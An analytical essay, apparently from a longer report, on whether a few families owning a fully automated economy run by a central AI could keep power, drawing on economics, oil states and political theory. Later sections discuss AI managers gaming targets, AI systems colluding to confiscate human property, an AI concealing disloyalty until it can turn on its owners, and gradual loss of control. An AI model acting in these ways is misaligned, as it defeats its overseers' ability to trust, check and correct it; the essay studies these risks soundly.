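Some of the early objections to planning really were about arithmetic, and computers have mostly answered those. Suppose an economy makes only robots and electricity. Each robot takes 2 units of electricity to build, each unit of electricity wears out a tenth of a robot, and the owners want 80 new robots for themselves. If R is the number of robots to build and E the amount of electricity:

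R = 80 + 0.1E

E = 2R

The solution is to build 100 robots and generate 200 units of electricity, which wears out 20 robots and leaves 80.

A real economy has far more products. Solving n equations of this kind by the standard method takes about two thirds of n³ operations, or 7 × 10^17 for a million products. Restrepo estimates that the world's computers perform about 10^21 operations a second, so together they could do this in under a thousandth of a second. A billion products would take them about eight days, or much less with methods that take advantage of most products using only a few others.

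A planner also has to choose between methods, such as the tunnel and the detour. The usual mathematical techniques for choosing calculate how much one more tonne of steel or acre of land would be worth to the plan. Economists call these shadow prices. They partly answer Mises, because a central AI system could use them to compare costs without anyone buying or selling.

### What faster computers don't supply

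The calculation produces a workable plan only if the numbers in it are correct. If a robot actually takes 3 units of electricity to build, the plan fails no matter how quickly the computer calculated it. Hayek objected that people scattered across the economy know such numbers and a planner doesn't.

Full automation would weaken this objection in a way that faster computers alone could not. Much of the knowledge that Hayek thought planners could never collect was held by workers, and machines would replace them. An experienced miller may hear that a bearing is about to fail but be unable to explain how they can tell. If a robot runs the mill, its microphones record the sound, and the central AI system can receive the recording at once.

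The central AI system would also have an easier planning task than socialist governments had. They had to guess what millions of people wanted, while the AI system would mainly have to satisfy a few families. It could give everyone else a standard ration, which would be simple to plan, though people might be miserable living on it.

Some useful facts don't exist until someone tries something. Nobody can look up the cost of a new kind of battery before someone has built one. Goldstein and Salib argue similarly that because even leading experts in AI research disagree about what will work, many companies have to make large bets, most of which will fail. A central system could run many experiments too, but it would have to pay for some that it expected to fail. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which adding agents helped much less when the agents were very similar, because their work overlapped.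 An economy run by copies of one model might therefore miss discoveries that rival systems would have made.

Incentives are another problem that computing power doesn't solve. Under central planning, a factory manager who expects a difficult target has reason to ask for too much steel and hide spare capacity. An AI manager has no career to protect, but if its training rewarded meeting targets, it might learn to do the same. Arbel and colleagues argue that AI systems pursue a task as they understand it, which may not be what their users intended. They expect that AI managers, like human ones, will need audits and careful limits on what they delegate to other AI systems.

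The families could also undermine a joint plan themselves. If twenty of them agreed to let one system allocate all the electricity, each would gain by exaggerating how much it needed. A market discourages this by making each family pay for what it takes. The problem wouldn't arise if one family owned everything, so a single plan would be much easier to run in that case.

The owners may not need a detailed plan. They could decide which power stations and chip factories to build, set a budget for each AI-run company, and let the companies trade everything else at market prices. Those prices would coordinate the companies' decisions, which Hayek thought no central planner could do. Large corporations already work somewhat like this, with headquarters allocating the money and divisions handling the details. The central AI system would still direct the economy in the sense the scenario requires,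 as long as it could overrule any company on the owners' behalf.

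## Whether owners who need no workers would share power or income

The scenario's fourth condition is that politics does not undo the concentration of ownership. Even if twenty families owned nearly everything and ran it through a central AI system, a newly elected parliament could still vote to take most of it away. The main reason to expect the condition to hold is that rulers have mostly shared power and income with people they needed, and after full automation they would need almost nobody.

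### The argument from need

The argument has three steps:

1. Rulers shared power and income with ordinary people because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. AI and robots remove those needs.
3. The sharing therefore ends.

Two theories of politics support the first step. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain why elites gave poorer people the vote. Suppose workers riot over the price of bread, and the landowners promise to lower it. The workers have reason to doubt the promise, because the landowners will still make the laws after the riot ends. If the workers get the vote, they can defend the lower price at every later election. Industrialisation helped by bringing workers together in cities, where they could organise.

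In this theory, elites share power because they fear a revolt, and only if sharing it costs less than repression. Suppose an elite has an income of 100. Democracy would tax away 20, and keeping order by force would cost 30, so the elite accepts democracy. If machines could keep order for 2, the elite would save 18 by refusing democracy.

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors start from the ruler's need for supporters. Suppose a ruler has $1 billion to spend on staying in office. If he depends on 1,000 officers and officials, he can give each of them $1 million. If he depends on 10 million voters, the same money comes to $100 each, and he would do better to build roads and hospitals that everyone can use. A ruler with an automated army, police force and tax office would depend on fewer people, so he would have less reason to build hospitals.

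Neither theory implies that useful people get a share of power. Slaves and serfs did essential work and had no say. In the Gulf monarchies, many migrant workers have very limited rights, while citizens who contribute less labour receive generous welfare. Workers gained influence when they could strike together and the authorities couldn't easily punish or replace them.

Under full automation, people could no longer strike, but they could still vote and riot. The second step of the argument therefore depends on machines replacing soldiers and police as well as factory and office workers.

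### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) apply this reasoning to AI in *The Intelligence Curse*. Laine also wrote the static-society essay. They argue that states and companies look after people because people bring in money and can threaten their hold on power. A state that relies on income tax gains from good schools, because educated workers earn more. Silicon Valley companies even did their employees' laundry, because an unhappy programmer could leave for a competitor.

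A government that took most of its revenue from AI companies would resemble a rentier state, which is funded by income from a resource instead of taxes on its workers. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest that the "intelligence curse" is taking hold when other governments' accounts start to look like those of Norway or Saudi Arabia.

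But this would be an ambiguous sign. A government that gets 75% of its revenue from AI companies is at least managing to tax them. Oil states also usually own their oil, whereas in this scenario the owners would own the AI, so the government might be more like a poor country that depends on one foreign mining company, which can threaten to leave.

Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to serve their people poorly. Saudi Arabia has reason to build up other industries because it can't count on selling oil forever, whereas AI wouldn't run out. An oil state also still needs people to work in its ministries and serve in its army, and AI could replace them too. Parents might still prefer human teachers, but the state would have no economic reason to pay for schools.

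The third step of the argument, that sharing would end, is the weakest. Drago and Laine give three reasons why states began to treat people better over the past few centuries: moral ideas changed, societies became rich enough to help the poor, and states gained from having free and educated citizens. Automation would remove the third reason but make help far more affordable. Sharing would end only if the states' self-interest had been the main reason for it.

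Drago and Laine think it had, and cite the historian Ian Morris, who found that almost all farming societies became strictly hierarchical, while industrial societies moved towards freedom and education. This is good evidence that the way people produce things shapes their politics over centuries, but we can infer little from it about how long a particular democracy could hold out. Drago and Laine also don't think incentives always prevail.

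### What oil states show

Oil is the closest real test, because it also lets a government fund itself without taxing many workers. Drago and Laine's first example is the Democratic Republic of Congo, where 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 despite an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals. Congo is a poor test, because untapped minerals produce no income and the country has been through years of war.

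Drago and Laine take a better comparison, between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, from Eibl and Hertog's *From Rents to Welfare* (2023). Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor while the president's circle kept the oil money.

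Resource income alone therefore doesn't determine how a ruler treats people he doesn't need. Eibl and Hertog argue that a credible threat of revolt pushes autocrats to build welfare states. Oman's Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970 during a rebellion in the province of Dhofar, so he had good reason to buy loyalty. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory better than the idea that rulers look after people who pay taxes. A government that could use AI to detect and suppress any revolt would have less reason to build hospitals.

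Norway is the most encouraging case. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each resident, and it remains a healthy democracy. The usual explanation is that Norway had a stable democracy and a competent civil service before it found oil. Masi and Ricciuti (2019) found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that already had fairly strong democracies did not.

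Hadshar offered a less comforting explanation in her interview with 80,000 Hours. Norway's government may serve its citizens partly because it gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue, compared with roughly 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. If so, Norway's government could also stop serving its citizens once nearly all its revenue came from AI. Testing the two explanations against each other would require an established democracy that got 90% of its revenue from oil, and there is no clear example.

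Political scientists also disagree about whether oil harms democracy. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after adjusting for income. He suggested that governments with oil money can keep taxes low, which gives people less reason to demand a say, and can spend more on security forces.

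Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that oil-rich countries might have been authoritarian for reasons that predated their oil. So they followed each country over time, with data going back as far as 1800, and checked whether it became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such pattern, and some of their results suggested that resources had helped democracy.

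Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). They accepted that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but found that since about 1980 oil had made it harder for autocracies to become democratic. This changed, they argued, because foreign companies took most of the profits until governments gained control of the oil in the 1970s.

If Andersen and Ross are right, the danger comes from money that reaches an autocrat without passing through taxpayers. That is a serious warning about dictatorships that gain control of AI. It is weaker evidence about democracies where the money goes to private owners first, because preventing a democracy from forming is different from destroying an established one.

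### Soldiers and police

Weapons have changed the balance between rulers and ruled before. Drago and Laine cite an example from *Anarchy as Architect* (McInnes and colleagues, 2024). Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate everyone else. Iron was easier to get, so rulers could arm much of the population. Mass infantry then replaced the chariot elite, power spread more widely, and inequality fell.

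Automated armies could have the opposite effect. A human army needs thousands of people to follow an order, and some may refuse to fire on their neighbours. A robot army would need far fewer people, and the limits on what it would do would depend on its software instead of soldiers' consciences. Trammell and Patel, who are more optimistic about democracy than Drago and Laine, still accept that an obedient robot army could make revolutions much easier to suppress.

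The police could change in a similar way. The sociologist Michael Mann distinguished a ruler's freedom to give orders from the state's practical ability to carry them out throughout society. A medieval king could order almost anything but often did not know what people were doing a few valleys away. AI that could follow everyone's movements and messages would remove much of the protection that this ignorance gave people.

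None of this would automatically help the owners, because the army answers to the government. Families with vast data centres but no soldiers would depend on the officials who commanded the army, and those officials could tax them or take their property. To prevent this, the owners would have to control the government or the AI its forces relied on. Drago and Laine mention that cheap drones might also help rebels, but do not predict who would gain most.

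The timing of automation could matter as much as the technology. If office work and factories were automated decades before armies, people would lose the power to strike while the government still needed human soldiers, so they would have time to demand protection. Militaries often buy new equipment slowly, but Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that this worried her more than it reassured her, because an army with little practice in checking AI might rush to adopt it after a rival did.

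### How wealth could become rule

Hadshar explains how rich people who hold no office could come to make the important decisions. One way, which the static-society essay also describes, is to turn money directly into labour by using AI instead of hiring people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. With AI doing the work, nobody would have to convince so many people that a project was at least acceptable.

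This would make it easier to influence a government without breaking any law. Suppose a ministry has 40 people drafting a tax on AI profits. The owners could use AI to do the work of 40,000 lawyers and economists, finding loopholes, preparing court cases and writing a rival bill. The ministry could use AI as well, but to keep up it might have to rent computing power from the companies it wanted to tax.

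In an extreme case, one company or country could outgrow the rest of the world. If a company produced 1% of world output and doubled its output every year while everyone else grew 3% a year, it would produce 99% after about 14 years. No company earns 1% of world output today, and Hadshar calls the idea speculative because it depends on keeping a monopoly on the best AI. Existing governments might survive but be unable to enforce decisions the company opposed.

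A small group might also seize power outright by using its control over AI that the government or armed forces depended on. Mature democracies have almost never had coups, and few have slid all the way into dictatorship. But overthrowing a government in the past required many people to help or at least stand aside. AI could reduce that number, so the historical record is weaker evidence that democracies would be safe in the future.

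Both dangers could get worse if the public is uninformed or misled. People can't oppose a change they don't know about, and companies and governments may have reasons to keep their best AI secret. People's AI advisers might be biased, as in the Apex story, and a company might use AI to prepare a separate lobbying campaign for every member of parliament.

Hadshar says manipulation is the least studied of her routes, and people may turn out to be hard to manipulate. Competition between AI companies would also help, because voters could compare several assistants' answers. This works best if only one company stands to gain from misleading people. It would work less well for a tax on every AI company, because all the assistants might be biased in the same direction.

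### People who already don't work

Rich democracies already support millions of people who are retired, unemployed or too disabled to work, and let them vote. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar, asked why these countries would stop doing so just because more people were out of work. Hadshar agreed that values matter, but pointed out that most of the world's people don't live in democracies. She also thought opinions could change quickly, and in strange directions, once AI produced more of what people read.

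Pensions are weaker evidence against the dependence argument than they seem. Most pensioners used to work, and most workers hope to retire, so voters who support pensions are partly looking after themselves. Support for people who have never been able to work is a better counterexample, since taxpayers gain little from it. But these people are a small part of the population, so supporting them costs each taxpayer little.

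After full automation, nearly every voter would also be out of work and want the same thing from the owners, whereas disabled people today have to persuade a working majority to support them. In a functioning democracy, voters without jobs would win easily, so anyone making the argument from need has to explain why the government wouldn't carry out what those voters chose.

Trammell and Patel argue that redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments now hesitate to tax the rich heavily because people might work less or start fewer companies, but that would hardly matter if machines did the work and started the companies. Voters also tend to see income from inherited capital as less deserved than wages. The main difficulty would be that owners could move their investments abroad, which faster growth would let them do sooner.

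Trammell and Patel also dispute that people whose labour isn't needed would have no power. They argue that real power can come from being necessary for production or from being able to cause destruction, and that AI may make destruction easier, for instance by helping more people engineer viruses. They hope for a system in which citizens have enough leverage to demand a say but not enough to ruin the world. They compare this to people having to start going to the gym when their jobs stopped keeping them fit.

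The comparison shows why power might have to be distributed deliberately, but disruption is a much worse bargaining tool than labour because nobody can recall a released virus the way strikers can return to work. If millions of people could release one, even a decent government would want to watch them all closely, and the owners would have a good excuse to do the same. Trammell and Patel don't describe a safer form of leverage in any detail.

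Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that law and institutions do more than confirm who owns what. Courts, parliaments and regulators have their own powers and sometimes use them against the richest people in the country. In 1911, for example, the US Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil, the company that had made John D. Rockefeller the richest man in America. Rockefeller couldn't overrule the court, though the decision didn't make him poorer, because his shares in the new companies rose in value.

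This is a good reply to the claim that great wealth automatically turns into political rule. It would be weaker if AI systems supplied by the owners replaced most of the clerks, lawyers and officials in those institutions. Strong institutions could also become dangerous. Krier co-wrote a paper with Justin Bullock and Samuel Hammond, cited by Drago and Laine, on the "Despotic Leviathan", a state so powerful that its citizens can no longer restrain it.

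### What everyone else would receive

Owners who refused to share power might still share income, because doing so could become very cheap. In the earlier example, the elite paid 20 out of 100 to satisfy everyone else. If its income grew to 10,000 and people were content with the same living standards as before, those payments would take only 0.2% of it. Repression that cost 2% would be more expensive. A selfish elite might therefore choose handouts, but it would have no reason to let people vote as well.

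According to the static-society essay, if American billionaires' wealth grew about 70,000-fold, they could pay everyone on Earth $500,000 by giving away 1% of it. The same gift today would come to about $7 a person. The table shows how the gift would grow and how long this would take if wealth grew by 25% a year.

| Times wealth has doubled | Wealth compared with today | One-off gift per person | Years at 25% growth |
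|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $7 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | $114 | 12 |
| 8 | 256 | $1,800 | 25 |
| 12 | 4,096 | $29,000 | 37 |
| 16 | 65,536 | $470,000 | 50 |

Hadshar notes that over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. The gift after eight doublings would equal about 20 months of income at that level, which would help a great deal but wouldn't support anyone for life. If the billionaires gave 50% instead of 1%, they could pay $500,000 per person after 10 or 11 doublings, about 17 years sooner. The percentage would matter much more to people who were hungry in the meantime than the table suggests.

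The calculation also assumes that the supply of things people need would grow enormously. After 16 doublings, the billionaires would have about $400 quadrillion, or roughly 4,000 times what the world now produces in a year. If most of this wealth were computing power while food and land stayed scarce, $500,000 would buy far less than it does today.

Owners might not share their wealth even if they could easily afford to. Hadshar worries that people in poor countries would be abandoned, since rich countries already let people there starve when preventing it would cost little. Carvalho fears that people closer to the owners would be abandoned too, since families in palace households would have to go out of their way to help people they had never met.

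The number of owners could make a large difference. If twenty families had equal fortunes, one of them could provide the whole 1% by giving away a fifth of its own. Suppose each family had a 10% chance of being that generous, whatever the others did. There would be an 88% chance that at least one was, compared with 10% if a single family owned everything. Real families would influence one another, and the other nineteen might object if they wanted the land the poor lived on. Even so, relying on a single owner would be riskier for everyone else.

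Drago and Laine worry that a state that taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income could fall behind its rivals. The danger depends on the size of the payments. Suppose two countries have equally large economies, and each would grow 30% a year if it reinvested all its income. If one spends 1% of its income on its people and reinvests the rest, it grows 29.7% a year, and after 50 years a rival that reinvested everything has an economy 12% larger. If it spends 20%, it grows 24% a year, and the rival's economy ends up almost eleven times as large.

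Competition among the owners would therefore do little to stop them from giving everyone else a cheap ration, but it could make it hard for them to share much of the new wealth. A family or state that felt threatened might also want the land and electricity that other people used, however little it cost to feed them. Everyone else could be in more danger if the owners competed fiercely than if they felt safe.

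### What is wrong with living on gifts

Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she would be concerned even if everyone could live comfortably on handouts, because they would rely on the state's good intentions and couldn't threaten to strike as workers can. She adds in her profile that even well-meaning rulers would be tempted to break their promises whenever keeping them became inconvenient, since they would face no consequences.

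Depending on a wealthy family for income can do harm even if the payments never stop. Suppose everyone in two towns receives $40,000 a year. In one, the law guarantees the money, residents can sue if it doesn't arrive, and they elect the people who set the amount. In the other, the money comes from a family that can cut anyone off at any time. The family has never done so, but a journalist there would hesitate to investigate its business, and parents might warn their children not to joke about the family.

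The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this domination. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. By this standard, a slave with a kind master is unfree, and so are the residents of the second town, however large their payments are.

Everyone already depends on other people, but an employee who displeases a boss can look for another job, while someone who displeased the owners in this scenario might have nowhere else to go. Still, an employee who keeps quiet to please a boss would have more freedom with a guaranteed $40,000 from a family that left people alone. If the twenty families competed to attract residents, being able to move between them would give people some protection, but under a central AI system one decision could cut a person off everywhere.

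Generous rulers might also make mistakes that nobody could correct. Hadshar asks what would have happened if the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. People might live comfortably and still have no say in how their children were educated, whether AI systems had rights, or what people did with the rest of the solar system.

She concedes that rulers who felt completely secure would have less reason to censor or torture their critics, though some might still do so out of spite or fanaticism. Life under them could be pleasant, and many people might prefer it to a poor democracy. But people could live on wealth that machines produce without this dependence. Norwegians already live partly on money they didn't earn, and they elect the parliament that controls it.

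## Whether the owners would stay in control

The scenario's fifth condition is that the owners keep control, because they can decide what everyone else receives only while they hold power. They could lose control to the AI system that runs their companies, to the state that enforces their property rights, or to each other. The arguments about whether they would rest mostly on historical comparisons and reasoning about incentives.

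### What happened to the landed aristocracy

After full automation, the owners would be as unnecessary to production as everyone else. Machines would manage the factories as well as work in them, and a family's only link to its factory would be a legal claim on the profits. Europe's landed aristocrats were once in a similar position. Before industrialisation, they held most of the capital, lived on rents and dominated politics. They were well placed to make the huge investments that factories and railways needed, yet within 100 to 200 years they had become a minor political force at best.

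One explanation is that new kinds of capital earned far more than land and belonged mostly to newcomers. Landowners couldn't easily buy a stake in every new industry, because much of the growth came from small firms that reinvested their own profits. They also couldn't charge a mill owner the full value of a site, since only the mill owner knew how much the mill would earn. Investors also usually understand a business less well than the people running it, and this problem would be much worse if AI ran the business faster than its owners could follow.

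Even a small yearly transfer of wealth from the owners to AI systems would matter over time. Suppose the owners began with all wealth, and each year 1% of their share passed to AI systems that kept what they earned. The owners would hold half of all wealth after 69 years and a tenth after about 230. They might not mind at first, because if total wealth grew 25% a year, they would be over two million times richer by the time their share had halved.

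The British aristocracy kept its money for longer than this comparison suggests. In *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, Bond and Morton (2024) used the estates hereditary peers left at death to show that their wealth began to decline only after the First World War, and found no link with the price of farmland. According to The Conversation's *The British aristocracy*, the peers' average wealth peaked at over £20 million in today's money in the early twentieth century and later fell to about £5 million. It seems to have recovered since. *‘Greedy Bastards’* (2019), a blog post relaying a newspaper report, gives an average of more than £16 million.

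British peers are a favourable sample, however. There were only 322 when England and Scotland united in 1707, while France had perhaps 300,000 nobles before its revolution. The sample leaves out minor landowners who sold their land, and nobles in France, Russia and China lost much of their property in revolutions.

The peers also no longer dominated British politics by the end of the nineteenth century, when their fortunes were still near their peak. The comparison suggests that the owners' descendants could stay rich for a long time, but it counts against the owners staying in charge, which the fifth condition requires.

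But the people who displaced the aristocracy wanted wealth and votes for themselves. If every mill owner and mill worker had worked only to enrich the aristocrats, the aristocrats would probably still be running the country. AI systems might serve their owners that reliably, or they might pursue goals of their own. We can't tell from history which they would do.

### Losing control without a revolt

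Zvi thinks Trammell and Patel overlook the most likely winners, the AI systems themselves. He argues that the best returns would go to AI systems instructed to seek them, so if AI systems could own capital, they would end up with nearly all of it. If the law barred them from owning anything, they would find it hard to do business. He also suggests that AI systems might eventually join forces to confiscate people's property while respecting one another's, just as property has often been taken from groups with a lot of wealth and little power.

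An owner could try to avoid this by letting the AI trade in the company's name without keeping anything for itself, much as employees spend their employer's money today. This would work only if somebody could tell what the AI was buying and why.

Arbel and colleagues propose that AI agents should act through corporations. They accept that these corporations might come to control much of the economy, but reply that people could still vote and regulate AI. That is a reasonable answer for a democracy. In this scenario, though, the owners would already have made elections ineffective, removing a protection they might later need themselves.

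The owners could also lose control without any AI system disobeying them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from need to economies and cultures as well as states. Once AI can replace people, competition pushes every organisation to hand over more decisions to AI. If a family's companies make a million decisions a day and the family reviews a hundred, it sees one in 10,000. A rival that reviews none can act sooner, so the careful family falls behind.

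Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but decide less and less of what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet their basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The owners would probably be the last to face absolute disempowerment, but they could reach relative disempowerment quite early. For example, a family that chooses among three investment plans has little control if the AI wrote all three and the family can't think of a fourth.

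The AI could also influence what the owners wanted. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to often replace people as friends, advisers, therapists and romantic partners. An heir whose tutor, doctor and closest friend had all been AI systems might give only the orders those systems had encouraged.

A central AI system would weaken the part of this argument that depends on competition. If the owners had no rivals, they could take a month over each important decision and lose little. The pressure to decide quickly would return if another country had its own system and seemed likely to attack.

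*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption matters for predictions that disempowerment will happen, but less for this scenario, which already assumes full automation.

### The obedience dilemma

The owners would need an AI system capable enough to run an economy and obedient enough never to replace them. The abilities that let it manage mines, banks and power stations would also help it seize them. A less capable system would be safer for the owners, but they would need people to do the work it couldn't do, and those people could bargain with the owners.

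In his 2026 essay *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, Fernando Borretti ridicules the idea of building a machine "somewhere between God and the archangels" that obeys like a dog. He expects such a machine to regard its duty to serve people as a kind of neurological injury that needs fixing.

Greater intelligence would not necessarily make an AI system disobey its owners. A chess program can beat every human player without having any goal beyond winning at chess. An AI system's goals depend on how its developers trained it, so even a brilliant system might keep serving its owners indefinitely.

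The owners would find it hard to know whether their AI was loyal. A loyal AI and one waiting for an opportunity to turn against them could behave identically for years. The owners could ask a second AI to inspect the first, but then they would have to trust the second. Keeping control for long would also require extraordinary reliability. If the chance of losing control for good were 1% each year, the owners would have about a 37% chance of keeping it for a century, compared with about 90% if the annual chance were 0.1%.

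Developers haven't always got the behaviour they wanted. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile and occasionally hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Kulveit and colleagues report that models from other companies later slipped into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. They suggest that conversations with Sydney had spread online and ended up in later models' training data. Sydney did little harm and is an old example, but it suggests that if twenty families had separate AI systems that had learned from the same text, those systems could share a fault and so might not be independent safeguards.

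Depending on a few suppliers creates a similar risk. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of business use of language models through APIs, so one supplier's failure could affect many companies at once. It also argues that one party can lose control without another gaining it. The families, the government and the public could all lose control of the same system.

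### If the state turned on the owners

Borretti thinks the state would get rid of the owners before the AI did. He pictures a pyramid with machines doing all the work at the bottom, the state and its weapons at the top, and a thin layer of shareholders in between. Officials can give the machines orders directly, so nobody needs the shareholders. When a war comes and the state wants their factories, it takes them. In his example, generals and members of Congress replace the directors of the arms manufacturer Raytheon, and the AI that runs the company continues building missiles.

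Governments today have a practical reason not to confiscate companies, because doing so frightens away the engineers and investors they will need later. An obedient AI system wouldn't resign or work less hard after a confiscation. The more reliably it served whoever owned the company, the less the state would lose by seizing it. Owners who made their AI system obedient could therefore make their company easier to confiscate.

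The families might try to keep control even if they lost their shares, by having the AI obey particular family members regardless of who owned it. A government that seized the shares would then own machines that wouldn't follow its orders. It could imprison the family until they gave the orders it wanted, but they might threaten to shut down the electricity. The government would do better to ban such systems before anyone depended on them. It would have to act while it still had soldiers, or military AI, that the families didn't control.

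Rulers have often subdued rich people who had no armed force of their own. After winning a civil war in 82 BC, the Roman general Sulla had wealthy opponents killed and took their property. In 2003, Russian police arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the country's richest man, and a state oil company later acquired the main part of his business. *against the permanent underclass*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that today's capitalists may at best end up like Russia's oligarchs, who stay rich as long as they don't oppose the security services.

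Rich families have also taken control of states. From 1297, Venice's leading families restricted membership of its Great Council largely to themselves, and they governed until Napoleon conquered the city in 1797. The Medici, a family of bankers, dominated Florence for much of the fifteenth century without formally ruling it, and became its hereditary dukes in the sixteenth. Russia's oligarchs had great influence in the 1990s, when they helped pay for President Boris Yeltsin's re-election and bought state companies cheaply.

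The Venetian families filled the government's offices and commanded its fleet, so no separate group of officials could turn on them. The oligarchs depended on a president's favour, which his successor withdrew. These cases are too few to show how often the wealthy stay in control, but they suggest that buying influence is much less secure than running the government and its armed forces.

For the owners, that would mean controlling the army's AI. Borretti doubts that any state would allow this, since governments don't let companies own fighter jets or nuclear weapons. But the families could have power over weapons they didn't own. If their engineers, or their AI, maintained the software in every military drone, the generals might not be sure whose orders the drones would follow.

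Moving abroad would offer the owners limited protection. A family could transfer its shares overnight but would have to leave behind physical assets such as power stations. Zvi points out that governments can stop money from leaving the country and put pressure on weaker countries that shelter it.

Officials who defeated the owners might not stay in charge for long either. In Borretti's account, people are the slowest part of any military response, and a country attacked at night can't wait for its leaders to wake up. States that leave more decisions to AI defeat those that leave fewer, until leaders have only a ceremonial role.

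### Rival families

The owners would also have reason to fear one another. *against the permanent underclass* argues that any group of owners that won the AI race would shut down all other AI development, which would cut other rich people off from their main source of new wealth. Insecure rulers also tend to attack anyone with the means to overthrow them, so a large fortune could be dangerous to have, as it was for Sulla's opponents.

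The essay's longer comparison is with the Roman senators, who bought up land and made many small farmers dependent on them while relying more and more on soldiers from outside their own class. By the eighth century, military and church elites had replaced the senators as the ruling class almost everywhere in the former western empire. The essay compares AI to those soldiers. The comparison is very loose, and the senators' decline took centuries, so it is a poor guide to how long the owners would keep control.

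Fear of one another wouldn't necessarily leave a single family in charge. Suppose there are twenty equally strong families, any majority can take everything the others own, and no family joins a plot if it expects its partners to rob it later. If there were only two families, both would be safe, because neither is a majority. With three, any two could safely rob the third. With four, it would take three to rob one, and each of those three would know that the other two could rob it next, so nobody would start.

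By the same reasoning, groups of eight and sixteen are stable, but the sizes in between aren't. Sixteen of the twenty families would rob the other four, raising each winner's share from 5% to 6.25%, and then leave one another alone. The exact numbers depend on whether the families are equally strong and can foresee what the others will do. If one family were stronger than all the others combined, it could take everything.

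A central AI system would also need a rule for conflicting orders. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that money would keep its role unless a single AI system did all the planning. In that case, a family that owned 5% of the economy might only have its wishes given 5% of the weight in the plan. If a majority could change the weights, it could set the minority's weights to zero. If every change to the plan needed unanimous consent, any family could block a new power station until the rest paid it to agree.

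### Heirs and managers

A family that agreed on everything while its founder was alive could split after the founder's death. Charlemagne's grandsons fought a civil war over his empire before dividing it at Verdun in 843. Heirs to a central AI system could each take a copy and a share of the data centres, but the economy would then have several rival systems. If one heir took sole control, the others would live on an allowance that that heir could stop.

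The people who give the AI its instructions could be more dangerous to a family than the family's own heirs. Most owners wouldn't know how to check what their AI was doing, so they would rely on executives and engineers. One of them could change an instruction or keep a private way to override the system, and the owners might find out only when the AI stopped obeying them.

Writers have predicted a takeover by managers before. Milanović and Gilman (2026), in *La classe dominante ai tempi dell'intelligenza artificiale*, recall that in 1941 the political theorist James Burnham announced the end of capitalism. Burnham thought the state would take over production and hand it to managers, leaving any surviving capitalists to a life of leisure. Private owners survived in the United States, though managers often run the companies. Owners could dismiss a disloyal manager, sue him, or give him shares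 so that he gained when they did.

Owners would find it harder to dismiss a manager if the AI took orders only from him. Automation could also remove this problem, because owners who could talk to the AI directly would need no managers. But they would then depend on the AI's own reports to know whether it was following their instructions.

### How much room this leaves for the owners

Much would depend on whose orders the AI followed. Each possible rule would leave the families exposed in a different way:

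| The AI obeys | How the families could lose control |
|---|---|
| Whoever legally owns the companies | The state transfers ownership to itself |
| A majority of the families | The majority takes everything from the rest |
| Particular family members | They die, or someone forces them to give orders |
| The managers who operate it | The managers give their own orders |
| Nobody reliably | The AI pursues other aims |

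Scott Alexander, in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, calls rule by oligarchs a "tiny shoreline of possibilities" between annihilation and abundance for everyone. He doesn't argue for how small that range is, but owners could lose control in many ways, which supports his view that it is fairly narrow.

The owners may be more likely to stay in control than the list of dangers suggests, because the dangers aren't independent. A family with a dependable AI system could use it to watch its managers, plan its succession, and defend itself against rivals and the state. If the owners first made sure the system would obey them, they would have a good chance of dealing with the other dangers.

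But the same methods would work for a president or a general, who would already have an army. Private families would stay in charge only if they had dependable AI before the state did, or if they already controlled the state.

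## How likely the scenario is to arise

Nobody can calculate the probability of this scenario from past data, because no society has automated all its work. The best anyone can do is estimate the likelihood of the conditions one at a time and combine the estimates. Surveys and recent trends help with some of the conditions, but no published survey seems to have covered the whole scenario.

### Several conditions at once

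The scenario arises if the first five conditions hold. The sixth, that the arrangement lasts, matters only after that. If the five were independent and each had a 70% chance, the chance of all five holding would be about 17%. At 50% each, it would be about 3%. These figures are only illustrations, because nobody knows the true chances and the conditions certainly aren't independent.

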